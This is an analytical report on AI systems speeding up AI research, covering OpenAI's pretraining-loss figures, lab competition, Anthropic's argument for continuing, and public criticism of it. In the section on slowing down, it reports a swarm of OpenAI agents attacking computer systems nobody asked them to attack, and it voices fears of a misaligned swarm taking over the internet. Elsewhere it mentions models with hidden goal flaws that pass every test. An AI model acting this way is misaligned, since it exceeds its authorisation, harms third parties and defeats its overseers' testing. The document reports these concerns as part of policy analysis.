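where *C* is compute, *E* is the loss that no amount of compute can remove, and *k* and *α* are constants. If compute grows by the same factor every year, the removable part of the loss shrinks by the same percentage every year, so each year's fall is smaller than the last. For example, if the removable part starts at 0.4 and shrinks by 10% a year, the loss falls by 0.04, then 0.036, then 0.032. In 2026 OpenAI's loss did the opposite.

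The sevenfold figure is less certain than the acceleration. At 0.022 a year, the line falls by at most about 0.09 between 2022 and early 2026, and the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 alone was 0.08. Progress was evidently also uneven before 2026, so part of the contrast may come from comparing a short burst with an average over several years. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, draws the safer conclusion that pretraining has not stopped improving.

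### Why a faster fall doesn't show that AI caused it

OpenAI could have produced the same curve without help from AI. Larger training runs lower the loss. Better training data does too, particularly extra code, since OpenAI tests its models on code. Its researchers may also have found better methods on their own.

A change of priorities could have a similar effect. Epoch AI found that capabilities had accelerated once before, when developers began using more reinforcement learning after pretraining and letting models use more compute to reason before answering. These changes came within a few months of one another, so their effects are hard to separate. Similarly, if OpenAI had put more effort back into pretraining in late 2025, its loss would have fallen faster in 2026 for that reason alone.

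If OpenAI published the compute behind each model, outsiders could work out how much of the fall came from larger runs and how much from getting more out of the same compute. The commentator Tenobrus, quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thinks that efficiency gains are a very large part of the acceleration in AI research. If that is right, a contribution from AI is more plausible, because agents can run many of the experiments that lead to such gains. But people run these experiments too, so only a record of how OpenAI found each improvement would show whether AI contributed.

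Loss also doesn't measure progress made after pretraining. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov (2026) estimated how fast openly available reasoning models improved at the same pretraining loss. Their scores on Epoch AI's capability index rose 52% as fast as those of the best open models, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. So roughly half the progress in that group did not depend on lower loss. Ivanov is unsure whether this holds for closed models such as OpenAI's. If it does, a lab whose agents greatly improved its post-training could be speeding up while its loss fell at the usual rate.

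### What OpenAI says its models contributed

OpenAI says that its coding agent, Codex, contributed to insights about pretraining, according to *OpenAI首席科学家称深度学习研究或于2027年前后出现「雪崩式」加速* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 虎嗅网. The feedback loop requires this kind of help. How much Codex helped depends on how many of these insights there were and how soon people would have had them anyway.

OpenAI also says that its agents completed on their own 46% of tasks lasting two to four hours in October, up from 23% in March. If people did every task the agents failed, and lost no time to checking the agents' work or to failed attempts, they would have got through such tasks 1.3 times as fast as without agents in March (1/0.77) and 1.85 times as fast in October (1/0.54). The real gain on these tasks would be smaller because people do have to check the work, and the gain across all of OpenAI's research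 would be smaller still if its other work sped up less.

Before Pachocki's post, Yann Dubois, who works on post-training at OpenAI, discussed feedback loops from the company's own use of AI among the reasons progress suddenly felt faster. He was speaking in an interview that thetranscriptdesk published as *OpenAI's Yann Dubois*.

Pachocki expects the largest effect to come later. His post says that an "avalanche" of fundamental advances in pretraining, like the recent one in mathematics, could conceivably come as soon as 2027. He evidently does not count the fall in 2026 as that avalanche, although AI may have contributed to the fall. He has a reason to stress the danger, since he wants AI companies to agree on a common limit to development. But he also published figures that reveal OpenAI's progress to competitors, which makes the post more credible than an ordinary announcement.

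### Three measures that don't add up to one

The companies' main measures cover different parts of the feedback loop:

| Measure | What the companies report | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Share of code that AI writes | Anthropic: more than 80% of merged code. Google DeepMind: most production code. | How useful the code is, and how much sooner a better model arrives |
| Capability index | Anthropic: one jump in April, then the earlier pace. Google DeepMind: a steady rise. | What caused a change, and any ability that the benchmarks don't test |
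| Pretraining loss | OpenAI: falling about seven times as fast since early 2026. | What caused the fall, and gains from later training or from reasoning |

The table does not show that OpenAI is speeding up and Google DeepMind is not, because each has published only one of two measures, loss or a capability index. A company's loss could fall much faster while its capability index rose steadily. 虎嗅网 also cites a METR estimate that Anthropic's models have been improving at 1.9 times the historical rate, which could have more than one explanation. If two labs did speed up at about the same time, each may have had its own feedback loop, or both may simply have bought more compute.

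*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) argues that existing data, mostly from benchmarks, may not reflect how far companies have automated their research. It proposes tracking the extent of automation and its effects on progress and oversight. Pachocki wants developers to report loss so that outsiders can compare them, but loss depends on the text used to measure it. OpenAI measures its loss on its private code, so the companies would first need to agree on a common test.

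### Did Anthropic's example move its rivals?

The evidence that Google reacted to competitors is fairly strong. The AI news site tokenfeed quotes a memo in which Google co-founder Sergey Brin wrote that the company had to close a gap in "agentic execution" and "turn our models into primary developers of code". The word "gap" implies that Google was behind another company. Brin also required every engineer working on Gemini to use internal agents for complex tasks. This is very close to how Anthropic works.

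The newsletter Turing Post reports that Anthropic was the company Google's founders and its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, wanted to beat in selling agents to businesses. It also reports that Google moved the Nobel laureate John Jumper onto a coding team called Code Strike, and that he left for Anthropic within months. A team set up to make Gemini better at coding will probably help Google's own engineers too, although a company might form such a team purely to win customers.

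A DeepMind employee who had worked on training models told Axios that Google had not prioritised agentic coding while it was defending its search business against ChatGPT (*Google's slump in AI race driven in part by low morale*, 2026). This suggests that the company changed course because it had fallen behind. Google reorganised its AI work in August, and an anonymous engineer told Fortune (2026) that Google usually responds to underperformance by reorganising and moving compute and priorities around. Pichai presented the changes as a way to keep up momentum in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, a message with Demis Hassabis. Neither account shows that Google reorganised to copy Anthropic.

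Google had also been trying to automate this work long before Claude Code existed. In a talk published by Conffab, one of the people behind Pitchfork said they had started the project in 2018 at X, Google's research lab for ambitious ideas, to see how machine learning could improve the way people write code. At first almost nobody at Google was interested. In 2025 Google DeepMind introduced AlphaEvolve, an agent that searches for better algorithms. According to Sacra's *Automating research feedback loops*, AlphaEvolve improved Google's data centres, chip design and AI training, including the training of the models it runs on, which creates a small feedback loop.

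Google therefore probably did not get the idea from Anthropic. Competition from Anthropic and others more likely made it move faster and require its engineers to work with agents. Google might well have reached the same point later without that pressure, since its own models were improving and the method is an obvious one to try.

There is less evidence about OpenAI. Its technical staff used Claude's coding tools until Anthropic cut off their access in August 2025, so they knew from experience how well those tools worked. But OpenAI builds its own coding agent, Codex, and using an agent to improve the next model is an obvious step for a company that makes both. Anthropic's influence on what OpenAI discloses is easier to see. Pachocki links to an essay by Amodei on pacing the frontier when he explains why shared safety measures are urgent.

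Clark reproduces a joint statement whose signatories include people from Google and OpenAI and the chief executives of Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence. The signatories say that the leading AI companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that each faces "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. A lab under that pressure has reason to automate its research as soon as its own agents are good enough, whether or not Anthropic did so first.

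## Anthropic's reasons for continuing, and the November 2026 statement against it

Competitive pressure is also part of Anthropic's case for continuing. Its founders feared what powerful AI could do, and the company now uses Claude to make AI more powerful sooner. Its leaders believe the world is safer if the company continues than if it stops. On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a large group of scientists, lawyers and technologists issued a public statement disagreeing.

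### The argument for continuing

Anthropic has made its case across several texts, mainly the June essay *When AI builds itself* and two later essays by Dario Amodei. Together they amount to four premises and a conclusion:

1. Other developers would reach the frontier anyway. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that not building AI would deprive humanity of its benefits or leave it "in the hands of authoritarian powers".
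2. A pause by one lab would achieve little. Anthropic wrote in June that it would change who the front-runner is without creating the wider deliberation that is missing.
3. AI that speeds up research also speeds up safety research. Anthropic's example was the team of agents that worked on supervising strong models with weak ones. It thought future models might find safety solutions that people have not.
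4. A company at the frontier can warn the world with evidence from inside, as Anthropic did with its code figures. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, expects such publications to improve society's oversight of AI.
5. Anthropic can therefore make the overall risk from AI lower than it would be if the company did not exist.

All four premises are empirical, though nobody can test who would have led over the past five years without Anthropic. The conclusion also depends on the moral judgement that a company may expose people to a grave risk without their agreement if the risk would otherwise be greater. The size of the risk doesn't settle whether that judgement is right. The Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, who put the chance that AI kills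 all humans within a decade above 10%. Anthropic's reasoning depends on how much that chance would rise or fall if the company stopped, which is much harder to estimate.

Amodei calls his method for lowering everybody's risk a "race to the top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few do, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. The mechanism is plausible, but the evidence is his anecdote, and a rival can become interested in a practice without adopting it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, also worries that some candidates name a practice because it helps them fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead the rival about why it lost them.

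### What a lone pause would change

Suppose the leading company is four months ahead, every lab moves at the same pace, and the leader stops. Its existing model remains the best for four months. Then the runner-up takes the lead, and each new level of capability arrives four months later than it would have. A lone pause by the leader therefore delays progress by about the length of its lead. That delay is very short when the labs are close together, and there is no delay if the company that stops was not in front.

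The delay would be longer if rivals slowed down without a leader to catch up with. Google pushed its engineers towards agents at least partly because it had fallen behind, and Amodei concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic's strategy leads other companies to race towards superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) as well as towards better safety practices. Amodei adds in a footnote that the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that isn't leading. If so, Anthropic has a better case for staying near the front than for being first.

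### The pledge that Anthropic dropped in February

Anthropic applied the same reasoning to its own rules in February 2026. It dropped the central commitment of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which was never to train an AI system unless the company could guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*). Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer, said it "wouldn't actually help anyone" to stop training alone while competitors continued. The new policy commits Anthropic to transparency and to matching its rivals' safety efforts. The company called the revision a pragmatic response to changed political and competitive conditions and denied giving in to market pressure.

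The change follows from the argument: if pausing alone achieves little, a company that promises to do so is agreeing to lose ground for little benefit. But the change fits poorly with the race to the top. A demanding promise might shame rivals into matching it, and this was probably the most demanding promise Anthropic had made. The company also made its own standard depend partly on its rivals' standards by pledging to match them.

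### The offer to pause if others did

In June Anthropic wrote that the world would benefit from an option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development. It said it expected to slow or pause its own development if other developers at or near the frontier did the same and outsiders could verify it. Quartz (2026) reported that Jack Clark, speaking on CNN, compared the situation to driving a car with a gas pedal and no brake pedal.

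According to Anthropic, a credible pause would need:

- several well-resourced labs at or near the frontier, in more than one country, that agree to stop under the same conditions
- a way for each of them to verify that the others have stopped
- rules for what triggers the pause, what lifts it and who adjudicates.

Verification is the hardest of these. A training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo, and it uses general-purpose equipment that a company could own for other reasons. The temptation to cheat is also strong, since whoever secretly continues could take the lead. Anthropic cited the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty as a sign that countries can verify agreements about complex technology, but such arrangements took decades to build, and Anthropic thinks there is much less time now. The Council on Foreign Relations described the proposal as "an extremely complex process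 of AI arms control". Nolan thought a deal was unlikely while three of the main labs had upcoming share sales.

The offer requires nothing of Anthropic until its rivals accept, and the company phrased it as an expectation, not a commitment. Anthropic has since supplied part of the missing means of verification. In September Amodei proposed that every frontier company give outside evaluators, such as METR's, employee-level access, so that they could check whether the company keeps its commitments. Some bank regulators already work this way. Anthropic committed to this on its own and had begun working with such evaluators by November. These evaluators could tell whether a lab had stopped training, but only at companies that let them in.

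At the end of November, though, Amodei wrote that stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable". The difficulty of verification explains "infeasible", but "undesirable" is a separate objection that would apply even to a pause everyone could verify. His reasons were that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that he believes it can be built safely. A short, verified pause that included China would not obviously conflict with any of these, so he may still stand by the June offer, although rivals now have more reason to doubt it.

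### The November statement

*The MisAnthropic Statement* is three sentences long. Its signatories write that Anthropic warns that people could lose control of self-improving AI and that it could put too much power in a few hands, "yet races to build it first". They accuse the company of using its safety branding to court investors, employees and the public while weakening its pledges and lobbying for self-serving regulation. They conclude that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". A short introduction acknowledges that Anthropic's rivals are in the same race, but singles out Anthropic for presenting itself as a safety company.

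The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, organised the statement. By 24 November more than 1,000 people had signed, according to its newsletter, *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). The signatories include the psychologist Steven Pinker, the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Lee Glashow, the Turing Award winner Judea Pearl, three Fields medallists, and the law professors Laurence Tribe and Lawrence Lessig. They also include Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face; Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI; Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute and wants AI development to slow down; and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to speed it up. In *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026), Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, says people in the coalition "disagree on almost everything".

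The mix of signatories shows that distrust of Anthropic is broad, but they cannot all want the same remedy. They don't ask Anthropic to pause in the statement. A signature is therefore evidence that someone objects to the company's combination of warnings and ambition, but little evidence of whether that person thinks a pause by Anthropic alone would help.

The charge of inconsistency is well supported. Constantin reports the center's complaint that Anthropic warns about recursive self-improvement while pitching it to investors as a core advantage, and in November the company told investors that one of its models might soon cross Anthropic's threshold for AI research. But Anthropic openly argues that a careful company should build what it fears before a careless one does. Critics can refute that argument only by showing that the strategy makes the world more dangerous.

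The Future of Life Institute cites a METR report as evidence that Anthropic's pursuit of self-improvement has sped up AI development by nearly two times. If this figure is METR's estimate of how fast Anthropic's models have been improving, extra compute may account for some of the gain.

As an alternative to pausing alone, Anthony Aguirre, the institute's president, proposes that Anthropic immediately stop its drive for self-improvement and push for binding laws that make its competitors stop too. If the laws took effect before those competitors caught up, this would address the worry about who would lead.

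Some of the sharpest criticism comes from people who have worked at AI companies. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes how more than 100 protesters outside Anthropic's headquarters demanded a ban on recursive self-improvement on the day of the share sale. One of them was Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had left Anthropic in September. Coxon told City AM that people at the company understand the stakes but believe "no one else will act responsibly", so they must do it themselves. Amodei gives a similar account, but Coxon rejects the conclusion.

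Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company most likely "to get everyone killed". That could be true even if Anthropic were the most careful lab, because the lab in the lead is the most likely to build a dangerous system first.

### How Anthropic and others replied

An Anthropic spokesperson told Nolan that the company had tried to show that "it's possible to build AI carefully and succeed commercially", and that it was still true to its vision. This reply repeats the race-to-the-top argument without answering the point about self-improving AI.

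In his essay of 30 November, Amodei denies that the race to the top means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI, and says Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or parts of its lead for its mission. He also outlines a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, set a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and regulate the pace of frontier AI development as a whole.

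Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is unsure whether it can be right to build a technology that threatens everyone because you expect to do it more safely than others (So8res, 2026, *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*). But he is confident that anyone who does so must also do everything possible to change the circumstances that seem to require it. By that standard, Anthropic's lobbying record is mixed. Its draft bill leaked in October, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, judged it not clearly better than no law because it would have overridden so much state law. In November, Amodei wrote that a federal law should mostly set minimum requirements and that states should be free to go further in most areas, a position Mowshowitz strongly supported.

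In September, Karpf (2026) objected in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* to letting the industry regulate itself, and pointed out that Amodei's company was winning the race whose pace Amodei proposed to set. The kind of law Amodei now describes would partly meet this objection because a public agency would enforce it, but until such a law passes, Anthropic decides how much to slow down.

### How much Anthropic has slowed down

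In September Amodei gave two reasons for slowing the pace at which models improve. The first was that a swarm of OpenAI agents had attacked computer systems nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable but equally misaligned swarm could take over the entire internet. The second was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation. Anthropic had been more cautious in August, when it formally found that AI had not doubled the pace of its research.

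Anthropic then acted on its own. It delayed pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and moved more than 100 technical staff from teams that advance the frontier to alignment and related work, according to Rojas's *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (2026). BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research that aims to make future models more capable. Amodei suggests that a law should start with a wait of 60 to 90 days.

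Lifland (2026) estimated the effects in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, using a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project. The estimates are medians with wide uncertainty.

| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run, while research continues | 2 to 3 days before dangerous capabilities arrive |
| 14-day wait for every new model | 2 weeks before AI fully automates AI research, and 4 weeks before it automates nearly all white-collar work |
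| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | About 2 months, and 3.5 to 5 months |

Delaying pretraining gains so little time because researchers keep improving their methods during the wait and use them when the run begins. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates this delay and considers the 14-day wait useful practice. Häggström (2026) is scathing about the wait in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, comparing Anthropic to a driver near a cliff in thick fog who slows from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour. Häggström assumes that six more generations of Claude would be enough to reach a critical level of capability, in which case the 14-day waits would total at most 84 days.

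The wait's scope matters more than its length. It applies only to capabilities research, so Anthropic's safety researchers can use each new model two weeks before their colleagues do.

### Does safety research gain as much as capability research?

Anthropic's case depends most on how AI changes the balance between the two kinds of research. Suppose that, without AI's help, dangerous systems would arrive in *T* years and adequate safety methods in *U* years. If AI makes capability progress *c* times as fast and safety progress *s* times as fast, safety is ready in time when

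*U*/*s* ≤ *T*/*c*, or equivalently *s*/*c* ≥ *U*/*T*

Suppose, purely for illustration, that *T* is four years and *U* is six:

| Capability speed-up | Safety speed-up | Dangerous systems arrive | Safety methods ready | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 4 years | 6 years | 2 years late |
| 2 times | 2 times | 2 years | 3 years | 1 year late |
| 2 times | 1.5 times | 2 years | 4 years | 2 years late |
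| 2 times | 3 times | 2 years | 2 years | Just in time |

Doubling the speed of both safety and capability research cuts the dangerous period from two years to one, but the models still advance by two ordinary years' worth before safety catches up. Equal speedups are therefore enough only if safety research was already on course to finish in time. Amodei evidently doubts that it was, since he wants capability to slow down so that risk prevention can keep up. On his own view, safety research has to speed up more than capability research does.

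Capability research has an advantage over safety research because its results are easier to check. If a change to the training method is bad, the model usually scores worse or the run crashes. But a model with a hidden flaw in its goals can pass every test and misbehave only in a situation that nobody tried. Anthropic's automated alignment researchers beat human ideas on faults that already had benchmarks, so some safety work can gain a great deal. The gain is much less certain for faults that nobody knows how to measure. Anthropic acknowledged in June that people may be unable to build and verify the tools needed to tell whether misalignment is growing from one model to the next.

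Safety research may depend less on compute than capability research does, in which case faster staff would speed it up more. Those automated researchers needed very little compute for each test, whereas a promising change to pretraining eventually needs a large run. Under the formula in Ryan Greenblatt's post for Redwood Research, staff who work four times as fast speed up research 2.14 times if labour has an exponent of 0.55, and 2.64 times if it has an exponent of 0.7. If capability research had the lower exponent and safety research the higher, safety research would speed up about 1.23 times as much as capability research, which is less than the 1.5 times that the example requires.

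A company can also change the balance by moving compute. Suppose a lab gives 20% of its experiment compute to safety research and 80% to capability research, and both have an exponent of 0.55. If the lab raises safety's share to 40% while its staff work four times as fast, safety research goes 2.93 times as fast as before and capability research 1.88 times. The ratio between them is 1.56, which is just enough in the example. So the premise depends partly on how Anthropic chooses to divide its compute, and outsiders could check it if the company published the split. Amodei says only that it has always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to AI risks. The 100 or more staff who changed teams are about 2% of a company of more than 5,000, though a larger share of the technical teams they came from.

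The split would be hard to audit because safety and capability work overlap. Constitutional AI began as a way to train safer models and also saved human labour in building them. An agent that reports its results honestly is safer, and also more useful for making the next model more capable. Progress in capability can help safety too. Amodei argues that a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to show the behaviour that now worries researchers. He calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine" for learning what can go wrong.

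Some safety measures can hardly speed up. Anthropic pointed out in June that more intelligence cannot make elections happen sooner than a constitution dictates. Governments also need time to pass laws, train inspectors and come to trust one another. Suppose that took three years in the example. Without AI's help, the rules would be in place a year before dangerous systems arrived, but if the pace of capability progress doubled, they would come a year after.

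Researchers also disagree about how much safety work remains. Amodei believes that spending an extra year or two on alignment could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, even with AI speeding up safety research. They are partly answering different questions, since a greatly reduced risk can still be large. But the disagreement affects what they recommend. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, seek an agreement with China, and resume slowly only if China refuses. Amodei thinks careful companies can keep building at a slower pace.

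Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic may be the best available developer and still fall short of what the situation needs, a position between those of the company's defenders and its critics. A careful leader is valuable if its methods can solve the remaining problems, but if the problems go well beyond those methods, reaching them sooner does harm, however good the leader's intentions. Amodei has promised that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. The pledge Anthropic dropped in February would have required it to stop on weaker grounds, whenever it could not guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate.
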